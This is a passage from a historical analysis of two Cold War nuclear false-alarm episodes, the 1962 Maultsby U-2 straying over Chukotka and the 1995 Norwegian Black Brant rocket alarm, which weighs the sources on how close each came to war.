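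When, by his clock, he should have reached the pole, Maultsby made the standard turn to reverse course, 90 degrees left and then 270 degrees right. Every direction from the pole is south, so a moderate error in heading there can take a pilot to a different continent. Eielson lies near longitude 147 degrees west and Pevek, the Soviet airfield that first sent fighters after him, near 170 degrees east, so their directions from the pole are only about 43 degrees apart. Maultsby may never have reached the pole, as Dobbs points out, so nobody can say exactly where he went wrong.

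### Over Chukotka

Maultsby was supposed to meet the rescue plane near the coast an hour before he was due to land, but he couldn't find it. Its crew fired flares every five minutes, but he saw none. They asked him to name a star, and he reported Orion about 15 degrees to the left of the plane's nose. Orion was in the southern sky, so he was flying roughly south, and the crew told him to steer 10 degrees left.

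Within minutes an unfamiliar voice came over the same radio, used Maultsby's call sign and told him to steer 30 degrees right. Later it told him to turn right again, which would have taken him deeper into the Soviet Union. He challenged the speaker with a code and got no reply. Dobbs presumes, without a Soviet source, that Soviet operators were trying to lure him in.

Maultsby crossed the north coast of the Chukotka Peninsula, which faces Alaska across the Bering Strait, at about noon. Soviet radar had already detected him. A Kennedy Library chart shows MiG fighters leaving Pevek three minutes before the time Dobbs gives for the border crossing, according to National Security Archive (2008), a collection of documents published alongside Dobbs's book. At least six fighters took off from Pevek and from Anadyr, on the southern side of the peninsula. They could climb to about 60,000 feet, but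 the U-2 was at 70,000. The Pevek fighters followed it from below for some 480 kilometres, then turned back to refuel, and the Anadyr group took over.

At Eielson, Lieutenant Fred Okimoto, the navigator who had planned the route, used the sunrise to work out where Maultsby was. He saw a red glow on the eastern horizon and asked by radio whether Maultsby could see the sun coming up. Maultsby couldn't, and since the sun rises later farther west, the plane had to be hundreds of kilometres west of Alaska, over Soviet territory.

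Maultsby needed to turn left until Orion was off his right wingtip. Orion was in the southern sky, so he would then be heading east. (The National Security Archive mistakenly says "westwards".) The signal from Alaska was fading, and the last instruction he heard was to turn left by 15 degrees. Then he picked up balalaika music from a radio station somewhere ahead and understood what had happened. He turned until the station was behind him and Orion was off his right wing. By then he was about 480 kilometres inside the Soviet Union.

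He had taken off with enough fuel for nine hours and 40 minutes. With 12 minutes of fuel left, he switched off the engine to save the rest for an emergency and began to glide. Dobbs places him above the Bering Strait at that point, which fits the distances better than ArcticToday's account, which places him hundreds of miles inside Soviet territory. A U-2 could glide no more than about 400 kilometres, which would hardly have got him from there across the rest of the peninsula and the strait.

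The U-2 held its altitude for at least ten minutes without power before it started to descend. Two American F-102 fighters appeared beside it at 25,000 feet. The pilot landed on an ice strip at Kotzebue, on Alaska's west coast, after ten hours and 25 minutes in the air, the longest U-2 flight on record.

### Who knew, and when

Strategic Air Command followed much of this as it happened. Soviet air defence crews had to share radar tracks across the whole country within moments, so they couldn't use strong encryption. Their radio signals bounced off the upper atmosphere and reached American listening posts thousands of kilometres away. Intelligence officers at the command's headquarters in Nebraska plotted the U-2 and the MiGs on a large screen.

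| Washington time | Event |
|---|---|
| 11:56 a.m. | Soviet fighters take off from Pevek |
| 11:59 a.m. | Maultsby enters Soviet airspace |
| 12:29 p.m. | Fighters from Anadyr attempt to intercept him |
| About 12:30 p.m. | General Thomas Power, head of Strategic Air Command, hears of the intrusion while playing golf |
| 1:28 p.m. | Maultsby switches off his engine |
| 1:41 p.m. | McNamara hears that a U-2 is missing |
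| 1:45 p.m. | McNamara telephones President Kennedy |
| 1:47 p.m. | The Pentagon informs the State Department |
| 2:25 p.m. | Maultsby lands at Kotzebue |

If Power's staff told Maultsby exactly where he was, Soviet listeners might realize that the Americans were reading their radar traffic, which was a closely guarded secret. So Strategic Air Command at first withheld what it knew, and the rescue crew and the navigators at Eielson had to work out the plane's position from the stars and the sunrise. The secrecy probably kept Maultsby over the Soviet Union longer, and he was still angry about it when he died in 1998.

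The command was also slow to tell its civilian superiors. McNamara was meeting the Joint Chiefs of Staff when General Curtis LeMay, by now the air force chief of staff, learned that a U-2 was "lost off Alaska". McNamara said he must tell the secretary of state, Dean Rusk, at once and left the room at 1:41, according to the State Department's *Notes from transcripts of JCS meetings, October 27*. That was an hour and 42 minutes after the U-2 crossed the border, and more than an hour after Power heard of it. Maultsby was already gliding towards Alaska, so neither McNamara nor Kennedy had any say in how American forces responded while the plane was in Soviet airspace.

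An air force general, David Burchinal, gave a more dramatic version in a 1975 interview. He recalled McNamara rushing out of the meeting, yelling that this meant war with the Soviet Union and that the president must get on the hotline to Moscow. The hotline didn't exist until after the crisis, and the National Security Archive suggests that Burchinal embellished the story. The meeting notes record no outburst. They are only a summary and might have left one out, but they show McNamara back in the meeting within minutes, discussing Cuba with the chiefs.

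In its next report, at two o'clock, the Pentagon told the White House that the pilot had apparently had "gyro trouble", that a radio direction finder had picked him up near Wrangel Island, off the north coast of Chukotka, and that he seemed to have flown over or close to Soviet territory. Strategic Air Command's officers had been watching his track across the peninsula for well over an hour, so the report could have been much more precise. Whoever wrote it may not have known about the intercepts, or may have been protecting them.

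Kennedy laughed sourly when he heard the news and said "there's always some son of a bitch who doesn't get the word". McNamara soon learned that a second U-2 had taken off on the same polar route after Maultsby. He ordered it back and stopped the sampling flights.

At four that afternoon Rusk described the incident to the president's crisis committee. Kennedy's national security adviser, Bundy, recorded in *NSC Executive Committee record of action, October 27* that the president decided to say nothing about it unless the Soviets did. Kennedy may have wanted to avoid a second dispute during the missile crisis. The Soviet government got no explanation of the flight until the following afternoon, so anyone in Moscow who suspected an attack would not have been corrected before then.

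### The fighters with nuclear missiles

As the Soviet fighters turned east, Strategic Air Command asked the air force in Alaska to send up two F-102 interceptors from Galena, in the west of the state. The interceptors were to guide Maultsby home and keep the MiGs out of American airspace, according to HistoryNet. Earlier that week, when the squadron moved to a higher state of alert, technicians had replaced the F-102s' conventional missiles with nuclear ones.

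In theory only the president could authorize a pilot to use them, but Dobbs writes that the pilot could fire by pushing a few buttons, and nobody could stop him because he was alone in the cockpit. One of the two pilots, Lieutenant Leon Schmutz, was 26 and not long out of flight school. He wondered what he would do if he met a MiG, because he had no other weapon.

American commanders had tried to avoid this situation. Ray explains in *Nuclear Armament*, the official history of nuclear weapons in the Air Defense Command, that interceptors normally couldn't take off with nuclear weapons unless the country was at DEFCON 1 or had declared an air defence emergency. Fighters on call to identify unknown aircraft therefore carried conventional missiles. In October 1962 the command never went above DEFCON 3, but the Joint Chiefs made an exception so that 169 interceptors could take their nuclear weapons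 with them to safer bases, not so that they could be sent towards Soviet fighters.

The Galena fighters came under the Alaskan Air Command, which may have had different rules or special permission. Dobbs doesn't identify anyone who approved sending them up with nuclear missiles. The crew that loaded the missiles had followed normal procedure for the alert, and the officers who ordered the takeoff may have used the fighters they had ready. Some retellings make this seem less irregular than it was. *A U-2 Spyplane Went Missing Over the North Pole*, in The National Interest, describes American forces worldwide as being at DEFCON 2, when only Strategic Air Command was at that level.

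The missile, the GAR-11, was less powerful than popular accounts suggest. It was a nuclear version of the Falcon that weighed about 250 pounds and homed on its target by radar. Dobbs writes that one F-102 carrying it could destroy a fleet of bombers, and ArcticToday gives it a destructive radius of half a mile. Ray puts its lethal range against a large Soviet bomber at 200 to 400 feet. The missile could have destroyed one aircraft, or several flying very close together. The larger figures seem closer to those for the Genie, a bigger nuclear rocket that other American interceptors carried.

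The missile was also unreliable. In test firings between May and July 1962, nearly all the missiles came close enough to the target, but the fuze meant to set off the warhead failed about half the time. The Air Defense Command was still testing a replacement in early 1963. If a pilot had fired one of the missiles over the Bering Strait in October, there is a fair chance that its warhead would not have exploded.

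### Khrushchev's letter and Kennedy's reply

The Soviet government made the flight public the next day. In *Letter From Chairman Khrushchev to President Kennedy, October 28, 1962*, Khrushchev (1962) agreed to remove the missiles from Cuba, which ended the most dangerous part of the crisis, and then complained about American aircraft. He asked whether the intrusion over Chukotka was a provocation. He wrote that such a plane "could be easily taken for a nuclear bomber" when everything was ready for combat, and that this might push the Soviet Union to "a fateful step". He added that the Americans had long said they kept nuclear bombers constantly in the air.

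Khrushchev dated the flight to 28 October, which was correct in Chukotka. The region lies across the International Date Line from Alaska, and it was already early on the 28th there when Maultsby arrived.

TASS, the Soviet news agency, sent Khrushchev's letter out to the world in English, though Dobbs calls it a private message. The passage is weaker evidence as a result, because Khrushchev was backing down in public and had an obvious interest in showing that the Americans had behaved recklessly. He may also have been frightened. But he only asks what could have happened, and doesn't say that any Soviet officer or leader mistook the plane for a bomber. He calls it a reconnaissance plane in the same passage, so he knew roughly what it was by the time he wrote the letter.

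Later writers have presented the question as fact. *5 cold war close calls*, an article on the History Channel's website, states that the Soviets sent up their MiGs because they were worried that the U-2 could be a nuclear bomber. There is good documentation of the takeoffs but not of that worry. Soviet air defence crews would have sent fighters after any American military aircraft that crossed the border during the crisis.

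Neither Dobbs nor the National Security Archive cites a Soviet order, radar log or memoir showing what anyone thought the aircraft was while it was in the air. Even their accounts of the MiGs' movements rely on American charts of intercepted signals. The best evidence is therefore indirect, and most of it counts against the theory that the Soviets mistook the plane for a bomber. It was alone and flew some 10,000 feet above the MiGs' maximum altitude, well above the B-52s and B-47s that made up most of the American bomber force. Soviet crews had also been tracking U-2s since 1956.

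The strange voice on the radio, if it was Soviet, also suggests that the plane wasn't taken for a nuclear bomber. Someone who believed it carried a hydrogen bomb would have had little reason to invite it farther in. But that inference depends on Dobbs's guess about who was speaking, and a local radio operator's opinion may never have reached Moscow.

Kennedy answered within hours, before the official text of the letter had reached him. Kennedy (1962) wrote in *Department of State Telegram Conveying President Kennedy's Reply to Chairman Khrushchev* that the plane carried neither weapons nor cameras and was sampling the air because of the Soviet nuclear tests. He said the pilot had made "a serious navigational error" on turning south, expressed regret for the incident and promised precautions against another.

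Kennedy's explanation was true in substance but simplified the flight. He wrote that the pilot had immediately called for help and been guided back to his home base by the most direct route. Maultsby had spent more than an hour over Soviet territory, found his way out partly by listening to a Russian radio station, and landed hundreds of kilometres from his base. Kennedy also didn't mention that the fighters sent to meet Maultsby carried nuclear missiles.

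### An act of nature in an American plane

Maultsby blamed the northern lights. "It wasn't a stupid mistake on my part," he told his wife. "It was an act of nature." That fairly describes how he got lost, but Soviet radar picked up his plane, not the aurora. The plane was a military aircraft belonging to one side in the crisis, on a mission to gather intelligence about the other. The flight was therefore not a benign third-party event, although it was harmless in intent.

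Khrushchev made much the same point in his letter. At the end of August another U-2 had strayed over Soviet territory near Sakhalin, north of Japan, and the Americans had blamed bad weather. He accepted that the weather had been poor, but said it couldn't have carried an American plane across the border if the Pentagon hadn't ordered the plane to fly nearby. That intrusion lasted only a few minutes, and the Soviet government answered it with a diplomatic note (Naftali, Zelikow and May, 2001, *Tuesday, September 4, 1962*). The flight also broke Kennedy's 1961 promise to keep reconnaissance flights out of Soviet airspace. After a second intrusion in two months, a suspicious official in Moscow could reasonably doubt that either was an accident.

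### Could Moscow have taken it for the start of a war?

Roger Hilsman, the State Department's head of intelligence, feared that the Soviets would take the flight as a sign of a coming American nuclear attack. They could have mistaken the U-2 for a bomber, or its flight for a last reconnaissance before the bombers came.

Sending a lone bomber over Chukotka would have been an unlikely way to start a nuclear war. The region had tin and gold mines, a winter harbour for Arctic ships and some remote military posts. A serious American attack would have sent hundreds of aircraft towards much more important targets, and Soviet radar crews elsewhere would have started to see them. Maultsby was over the peninsula for more than an hour, long enough for the Soviets to notice that he hadn't dropped anything and that nobody had followed him. After a missile warning, leaders may have only a few minutes to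 wait for such evidence.

The reconnaissance theory was more reasonable. The U-2 was a spy plane, and the United States was preparing to attack, though the target was Cuba. That afternoon the Joint Chiefs were drafting a recommendation for a large air strike on the island, followed by an invasion. LeMay wanted to begin on Sunday or Monday. A Soviet officer who expected war might have suspected the Americans of testing the radar defences along a bomber route from Alaska. He would have had more trouble explaining the flight as a photographic mission, since Maultsby crossed Chukotka in the dark.

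Even a leader who drew the wrong conclusion would have had to take several more steps before a nuclear war began. Soviet intercontinental missiles were few in 1962 and slow to prepare, and firing them first would have meant almost certain destruction by a much larger American force. Khrushchev instead agreed to withdraw his missiles from Cuba. Dobbs thinks the flight did some good by reminding both leaders of the growing risk of accidental war. That may be true, but Khrushchev said he was withdrawing the missiles because Kennedy had promised not to invade Cuba, and he listed the flight among his grievances. On this evidence, a Soviet nuclear attack in response to the U-2 was very unlikely.

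### A battle over the Bering Strait

War could also have started without a decision by Khrushchev or Kennedy. Soviet fighters were chasing the U-2 towards Alaska while American fighters flew to meet it. If the two groups of fighters had met, one frightened pilot could have fired a nuclear weapon.

The American and Soviet fighters don't seem to have come close to each other. No account mentions the F-102 pilots seeing a MiG, and the Soviet pilots couldn't reach Maultsby as long as he stayed at 70,000 feet. He didn't begin to glide down until about 1:40, by Dobbs's timings, when he was over the strait or beyond it. To shoot him down then, the MiGs would have had to follow him towards the American coast, far from their bases and short of fuel, which had already forced the Pevek group to turn back.

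If the two sides had met, Schmutz or his companion would have had to choose between firing a nuclear missile and having no defence, and might well have turned away. If one of them had fired, the fuze might have failed. A successful shot would have been the first use of a nuclear weapon against an enemy since 1945. Leaders in both capitals would then have had to work out who had fired and whether more attacks were coming, and the Americans would have had to explain a flight they had decided not to mention.

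That day a Soviet missile crew also shot down a U-2 over Cuba and killed its pilot. When General Maxwell Taylor, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, asked in the evening whether to destroy a missile site in return, LeMay said no, because they had "little to gain and a lot to lose". The State Department's notes also record him pressing for a full attack on Cuba within two days, so his answer wasn't quite restraint. But it suggests that the loss of Maultsby's plane to a MiG wouldn't have led automatically to war, though a nuclear explosion would have been much harder to contain.

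Arthur Schlesinger, a historian and Kennedy aide, called 27 October "the most dangerous moment in human history", but he meant the whole day, including the events in and around Cuba. Dobbs writes that Maultsby "could have inadvertently triggered a nuclear war", but doesn't estimate how likely this was. Dobbs's evidence is strongest for the narrower claim that Kennedy didn't control his own forces as closely as he needed to. An air battle was probably a greater danger than a misjudgment in Moscow, because it required fewer people to make mistakes and could have happened before either government knew. The F-102s appear to have taken off before anyone told McNamara that the U-2 was missing.

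## The Norwegian research rocket of 25 January 1995

On the morning of 25 January 1995, Russian radar crews detected a rocket climbing fast off the coast of Norway. It carried instruments for studying the northern lights and was flying north, away from Russia, but for about ten minutes officers treated it as a possible American missile. The next day President Boris Yeltsin said he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time. This is probably the best-known case of a harmless event mistaken for an attack. Scientists recorded the flight in detail, but the Russian government has never published an account of what its officers and leaders did, so descriptions of their response rely mostly on recollection and inference.

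### The rocket and its mission

The Black Brant XII was a four-stage, solid-fuel sounding rocket that weighed about six tons. American scientists and their Norwegian partners launched it from a civilian range on Andøya, an island off northwestern Norway. They wanted to study a "fountain" of electrically charged gas that shoots thousands of miles into space from the daylit side of the upper atmosphere. Scientists had discovered the fountain with a satellite instrument ten years earlier, according to NASA's *Sounding of the Cleft Ion Fountain Energization Region (SCIFER)*. The rocket's path would take it through the region where the gas gains its energy.

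That meant flying very high, to a planned peak of 1,383 kilometres according to Postol (2022), *A Route to Armageddon*. The rocket seems to have gone somewhat higher. The Los Angeles Times' *‘Missile Attack’ on Russia Was Just a Science Probe*, published on the day of the launch, put the peak at 900 miles (about 1,450 kilometres), and NASA later put it at nearly 1,500 kilometres.

Norway had launched 607 research rockets from Andøya since 1962, and this one, a Black Brant, was the largest yet. Its last stage was due to come down some 1,800 kilometres to the north, beyond Svalbard. The other two rockets in the campaign were more typical. They were small weather rockets, due to fall into the sea about 100 kilometres from the range.

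The launch is usually the first example people give of a benign third-party event, though it doesn't fit the definition perfectly. Norway ran the range but was a member of NATO, and the rocket was American. *Taking Nuclear Weapons off Hair-Trigger Alert* (Blair, Feiveson and von Hippel, 1997) simply calls it a US scientific probe. A Russian officer who identified the rocket correctly would still have been looking at an American one. The label is still reasonable because civilian scientists launched the rocket in peacetime, for reasons unrelated to Russia.

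### The time of the launch

Blair and colleagues write that the rocket rose through the night sky. Forden and colleagues place the launch shortly before sunrise in one passage and the radar detection shortly after dawn in another. The project's countdown sheet settles the launch time as 06:24:48 universal time, which was 7:24 in Norway and 9:24 in Moscow. Deehr, the scientist in charge of the ground instruments, reproduces the sheet in the report *SCIFER-Ground-Based Observations*.

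A second source, an unnamed Russian air defence officer, gave reporters a consistent landing time of 9:48. Postol's planned flight of 22 minutes and 22 seconds would have ended at 9:47:10 Moscow time, and a rocket that flew a little higher than planned would have landed a little later.

The descriptions of the sky may be consistent. At that hour in late January, it is still dark on Andøya but already getting light farther east, on Russia's Kola Peninsula.

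Nobody could have predicted the exact launch time, because it depended on the aurora. The lead scientist waited at an observatory on Svalbard for green arcs against a red background, along with pulsations in the Earth's magnetic field. The launch crew could hold the countdown at two and a half minutes before liftoff until these conditions appeared.

### What the radar crews could see

The most important radar was at Olenegorsk, on the Kola Peninsula, about 730 kilometres from Andøya. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Norwegian Rocket Incident (The Black Brant Scare)* (2022) names it as the station that detected the launch. Blair and colleagues mention a handful of stations across northern Russia, and in 2014 the Russian army's newspaper attributed the episode to the radar at Pechora, according to Russia Matters' *This Week in History* (2020), a collection of Western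 and Russian accounts. Pechora may well have tracked the rocket too, but it is nearly 1,800 kilometres from Andøya. Because of the Earth's curve, the rocket would have had to climb to roughly 250 kilometres before Pechora could detect it, and by then all four motors had burned out.

The times below combine Deehr's launch time with the planned sequence that Postol gives, so the real events may have differed by some seconds.

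| Time after launch | Moscow time | Event | Planned altitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9:24:48 | Launch | 0 |
| 55 seconds | 9:25:43 | Third stage burns out | 58 km |
| 65 seconds | 9:25:53 | Nosecone comes off | 79 km |
| 74 seconds | 9:26:02 | Fourth stage ignites | 99 km |
| 93 seconds | 9:26:21 | Fourth stage burns out | 156 km |
| 11 minutes 38 seconds | 9:36:26 | Peak | 1,383 km |
| 22 minutes 22 seconds | 9:47:10 | Impact | 0 |

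According to Forden and colleagues, the first two stages never rose high enough for the radar to detect them, and the third burned out below the radar's horizon. They also think the radar detected the nosecone separating. If both points are right, the crew first detected the rocket between 55 and 65 seconds after launch.

From then on, the crew was watching the last two stages of a four-stage rocket, which resembled the first two stages of a Trident, the American submarine missile. The spent third stage followed the rest of the rocket at about the same speed and distance as a Trident's discarded first stage would. The fourth stage then climbed much as a Trident does while its second stage is burning, and finished burning at about the same altitude. Tridents also shed their nosecones at a similar height and speed. The radar's resolution was too coarse to measure the size of the pieces, which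 would have shown that the rocket was not a Trident.

Forden and colleagues say the radar's computers were almost certainly programmed to raise an alarm at this pattern, though they infer this from the physics and had no Russian record. Blair and colleagues give a slightly different account, in which the separating stages gave the impression of several missiles. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation writes that the officers detected what appeared to be a four-stage missile, which is hard to reconcile with a radar that could detect only the last two stages.

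*Nuclear Close Calls* (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, 2018) quotes Anatoly Sokolov, a general in the Russian warning forces, who later recalled that the duty officer reported a ballistic missile "which started from the Norwegian territory". If he remembered correctly, the first report should have raised doubts about a submarine launch, since submarines fire from the sea and the United States had no ballistic missiles in Norway. But when a radar first detects a rocket a minute into its flight, the launch point has to be estimated from the trajectory. Andøya is an island on the edge of the Norwegian Sea, so a launch there may have been hard to distinguish from one at sea.

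Sokolov added that on the best trajectory the rocket could have flown 3,500 kilometres, which he said was the distance to Moscow. Moscow is about 1,850 kilometres from Andøya. The rocket was due to fly almost exactly that far in the other direction that morning, so the general had more reason to worry about its range than if Moscow were 3,500 kilometres away.

The duty officers had a personal reason to pass the report on. In 1987 a German teenager, Mathias Rust, had flown a light aircraft through Soviet air defences and landed in Red Square. Nikolay Devyanin, an expert on the warning system, said that the officers did not want to become scapegoats for another incident like Rust's and had no time to ask for advice, so they followed their instructions as they had in dozens of drills.

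### An explosion meant to blind the radars

The rocket was heading north, so it wasn't going to hit Moscow. The usual explanation for the alarm is that the rocket could have been the first missile in a larger attack, carrying a warhead meant to explode high above the Arctic and blind Russia's radars.

X-rays from a nuclear explosion in space knock electrons loose from the air 60 to 80 kilometres up, and the resulting layer absorbs radio waves. The United States had observed such effects in July 1962, when it set off a 1.4-megaton weapon about 400 kilometres above the Pacific. Postol estimates that a warning radar would have been unable to see through such an explosion for tens of minutes.

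Russian radars were especially vulnerable. They worked at wavelengths of 1.5 to 2 metres, or 150 to 200 megahertz, because warheads reflect those wavelengths strongly. But the absorption, measured in decibels, falls roughly with the square of the frequency:

A ∝ 1 / f²

A radar at 150 megahertz therefore loses about nine times as many decibels as one at 450 megahertz, which is close to the frequency of the main American warning radars.

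The Black Brant's path made it look more like an attack. Common Dreams' *How a Nuclear Near-Miss in '95 Would Be a Disaster Today* (2015) describes the rocket coasting into the middle of the corridor that missiles from Grand Forks, North Dakota, would follow to Moscow. Postol's example of a blinding shot is a one-megaton explosion at 1,350 kilometres, very near the rocket's planned peak.

It is harder to establish that Russian officers were thinking about this at the time. Two Russian military publications gave the same explanation in 2014, but in nearly identical words, so one probably copied the other or both used the same source. A third Russian article, from 2018, reports that the military was researching this kind of attack at the time of the launch. All three appeared long after Forden and colleagues published their analysis. The theory fits the rocket's path, and officers in a warning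 centre would have known about radar blackout, but no document from 1995 shows anyone in Moscow raising it.

### How long the alarm lasted

The planned impact areas show where a correct prediction would have put the landing point at each stage. When the third stage burned out, the rocket was on course to fall at about 73.5 degrees north, some 460 kilometres from the range. During the fourth stage's 19-second burn, the predicted point moved another 1,350 kilometres north, over Svalbard and on to the Arctic ice. The predicted point was never in Russia. By 9:26:21, a minute and a half after launch, the rest of the path was fixed.

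So a good radar track should have shown almost at once that the rocket was not headed for Russia, and some officers claimed that it did. *Izvestia*, a Moscow newspaper, reported in 1997 that officers at the warning station had quickly judged the rocket harmless because it was heading towards Spitsbergen, the main island of Svalbard. But Blair and colleagues write that senior officers needed about eight minutes to determine that it was headed far out to sea, and Forden and colleagues cite reports that Russian leaders tracked it for roughly ten minutes, until it neared its peak.

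The two versions can both be true. The crew may have seen early on that the rocket would not land in Russia, while higher-ranking officers kept following it for other reasons. A Trident has three stages, so anyone who took the Black Brant's fourth stage for a Trident's second would have expected another motor to fire and change the path. The landing point also couldn't rule out the blinding theory, because a warhead meant to explode in space doesn't need to land anywhere. To rule that out by radar, officers had to keep tracking the rocket until it had passed the height where an explosion would be useful. An alert that ended near the peak, at about 9:36, fits that explanation well.

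A Russian government newspaper wrote in 2020 that, according to people who were present, the crisis lasted around half an hour. The rocket was in the air for only 22 minutes.

### What the satellites could add

Russia's warning satellites were in better shape in January 1995 than at almost any time since. Podvig (2002), in *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System*, lists satellites in all nine slots the Soviet Union had planned in high, elongated orbits. Each could watch the American missile fields for about six hours a day, so on average just over two had a view of them at any moment. A satellite in geostationary orbit backed them up.

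These satellites were designed to detect launches from the American missile fields, so they were useful even though they couldn't identify the Black Brant. There were no launches from those fields that morning. A shot meant to blind the radars would make sense only if other missiles followed, and the satellites would soon have detected any that were land-based. Forden and colleagues argue that this must have persuaded Russian leaders that the rocket was probably not the start of a coordinated attack.

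That left American submarines as a possible source of attack, because the older satellites could not detect missiles fired at sea. Russia had also launched a few newer satellites that were meant to do so. Podvig thinks that two of those in orbit could detect submarine launches in the Atlantic, but no satellite covered the Pacific. The military did not formally accept the newer system until the following year, and Podvig still considered it essentially experimental in 2002.

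In *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*, Forden states that Russia was poised for a few moments to launch a full-scale nuclear attack, but also that Yeltsin's display must have shown that no massive attack was coming. These two conclusions are hard to reconcile. The state of the satellites supports the second. The only evidence Forden gives for the first is Yeltsin's statement that he had activated the briefcase.

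### The notice from Oslo

Norway had announced the launch in a Foreign Ministry letter, dated 21 December 1994, to the heads of the foreign embassies in Oslo. On the day of the launch, a Norwegian defence spokesman told the Los Angeles Times that Norway had notified Russia and other countries on 14 December. He may have misremembered the date, or Norway may have sent an earlier message through another channel.

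The letter announced an "international scientific rocket campaign" between 15 January and 10 February, with launches possible between 5 a.m. and noon on any day. It named the three rockets, described the Black Brant XII as having four stages, and listed the areas where each stage would fall, for the benefit of ships. It asked the ambassadors to inform their national authorities and said no reply was necessary.

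A careful reader could have worked out that this rocket was unusual for Andøya, because its last stage would land within about five degrees of the North Pole. But the letter didn't mention how high the rocket would fly, how large it was, or that it might look like a missile on radar. Because nobody had to reply, Norway could not tell whether the letter had reached anyone who operated a radar.

Norway's advance notice had to pass from the Russian embassy in Oslo to the Foreign Ministry in Moscow, then to the Defence Ministry, and finally to the warning forces. Most accounts agree that it got lost along the way, but none identifies the office where this happened. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History writes that the message never reached Russian officials. That is probably too strong, since Russian officials confirmed on the day of the launch that Norway had given advance notice.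 The Jamestown Foundation's 1999 news item *Norwegian Missile Launch a “Routine” Event This Time* implies that the break came between the foreign and defence ministries.

It is also possible that the letter arrived but did not help. There had been more than 600 launches from Andøya, so an officer could have filed it as one more small research rocket and missed what was different about this one. The crew would then have expected a rocket that never came near their radar's horizon. In that case, the letter would have failed because it lacked detail, not because somebody mislaid it.

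### The missile that Russia did not shoot down

At 4:15 that afternoon, nearly seven hours after the launch, a military source called the Russian news agency Interfax and said that Russian forces had shot down a combat missile from a northern European country after it violated Russian airspace. Interfax published the story. The dollar rose briefly against the German mark, which tended to fall on bad news about Russia.

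About 50 minutes later the agency quoted a different source, in the air defence command, who gave a much more accurate account. The source said that someone had fired a missile from Norway, and that officers knew it would land outside Russia as soon as they observed its path. Russian officials later confirmed that Russia hadn't fired at it. Hours after the correction, unnamed people in the Defence Ministry were still telling Interfax that it was too soon to say whether the launch had been a test of Russia's radars.

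Nobody has identified the first caller. Interfax described him as well placed and previously reliable. Blair told the Los Angeles Times that day that the claim of an interception was "totally preposterous", because Russia had no working system that could have done it. He suggested it was a scare tactic, a rumour that had grown out of the radar report, or the work of a crank.

By the time of the call, the warning forces had known for more than six hours that the rocket was harmless, so the false report can't have come from confusion during the alert. The report turned a military episode that the public might never have heard about into world news, and Yeltsin spoke about the briefcase the next day.

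### Did the alarm reach Yeltsin?

The Cheget is the Russian "nuclear briefcase", a communications terminal that links the president to the military command. The defence minister and the chief of the General Staff have similar ones. Yeltsin told reporters on 26 January that he had used his Cheget for the first time the day before, had immediately contacted the defence minister and the generals he needed, and had followed the rocket's path "from beginning to end".

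Nikolai Sokov, a former Russian diplomat, gave a compatible account in 1997. He said the computers classified the rocket as a combat missile, and the warning system automatically activated every level up to the president's briefcase. Within minutes, officers assessed the situation and the alert ended. Alexander Pikayev, a Russian arms control expert, also accepted that the briefcase had worked. In *Alexander Pikayev*, a television interview for the American program Frontline, he took the episode as proof that the system was efficient. The Russian military took the same position.

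Podvig, who has studied Russian nuclear forces for decades, has become more doubtful over time that the alarm reached Yeltsin. He co-wrote the 2000 article by Forden and colleagues, which states that Yeltsin was directly involved in assessing the alarm. In *Reducing the risk of accidental launch* (Podvig 2005), he wrote more cautiously that the alarm seemed to have travelled all the way up the chain of command. In 2020 he told Russia Matters that it was "highly unlikely" to have got anywhere near Yeltsin, though it probably reached the command centre of the warning forces. He found it "quite plausible" that somebody had staged a scene with the briefcase for the president the next day.

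Podvig bases this on his understanding of how the system works and on conversations with people who knew it, all of whom were confident that the incident wasn't serious. This counts for a lot, but it isn't direct evidence of what happened in Yeltsin's office. Yeltsin's claim that he followed the rocket from beginning to end sounds like a boast, since even the radar crew missed the first minute, but he may have exaggerated his part in something that really happened. Sokov, a Foreign Ministry official, had left government in 1992, so he wasn't a witness either. On the present evidence, nobody outside the Russian government can tell whether the briefcase came on during the flight, after it, or only for show.

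### How close to war?

Peter Pry, a former CIA official, made the strongest claim. In a 1999 book he called the incident "the single most dangerous moment of the nuclear missile age", and he believed no leader had ever before opened a nuclear briefcase thinking an attack might be under way. Joseph Cirincione, an American arms control advocate, wrote in 2013 that a global nuclear war had almost started by mistake. Vladimir Dvorkin, who directed a research institute of the Russian Defence Ministry, told the *Washington Post* in 1998 that he saw no danger, "none at all". Podvig rates the incident 3 out of 10.

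Popular retellings mostly follow Pry. Smithsonian Magazine's *When Russian Radar Mistook a Norwegian Scientific Rocket for a US Missile* reports that people consider the incident one of the closest brushes with nuclear war. The history page of EUCOM, the US military command for Europe, states outright that Russia "almost launches a nuclear attack". NTI's *When Yeltsin Reached for the Nuclear Briefcase* adds that Russian submarines scrambled, but its short summary gives no source. The other accounts don't mention submarines, and Blair and colleagues note that Russia usually had only two of its 26 missile submarines on patrol in those years.

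These accounts differ on whether the alert spread to the forces that would have carried out an attack. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History writes that Russian nuclear forces went on high alert, and the *Washington Post* reported a heightened level of alert throughout them. Sokov had heard that the alert did not even reach the launch teams at missile bases. James Woolsey, who had stepped down as CIA director shortly before the launch, told Congress in 1996 that it was not a full strategic alert but "a greater degree of strategic inquisitiveness". His words support Sokov's account, since he had access to American intelligence for years and no obvious reason to play down a Russian alarm, but they are too vague to settle much.

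Cirincione makes a more specific claim about Yeltsin: "We believe his senior military officials advised him that he had to launch." None of the Russian accounts that Russia Matters collected confirms this. In the closest one, a 2018 article, someone offered Yeltsin the option of retaliating, and he chose not to hurry. Offering him that option is very different from advising him that he had to launch.

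Much of the disagreement is about how Russia would decide to launch. Blair and colleagues describe a system built for speed, in which detection, decision and launch order must all happen in less than 15 minutes, and leaders practise this regularly. Podvig replies that the Russian system is not designed to launch anything in response to a single missile, and that the standard procedure is to wait for nuclear explosions on Russian territory. His history of the warning system supports the first claim. Soviet planners required the system to detect a massive attack but not isolated launches, and they left submarine missiles outside the scope of the first satellites because they didn't think those alone were a serious threat. *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces* describes Russian plans as assuming that a serious international crisis would come before any decision to use nuclear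 weapons. There was no such crisis with the United States in January 1995.

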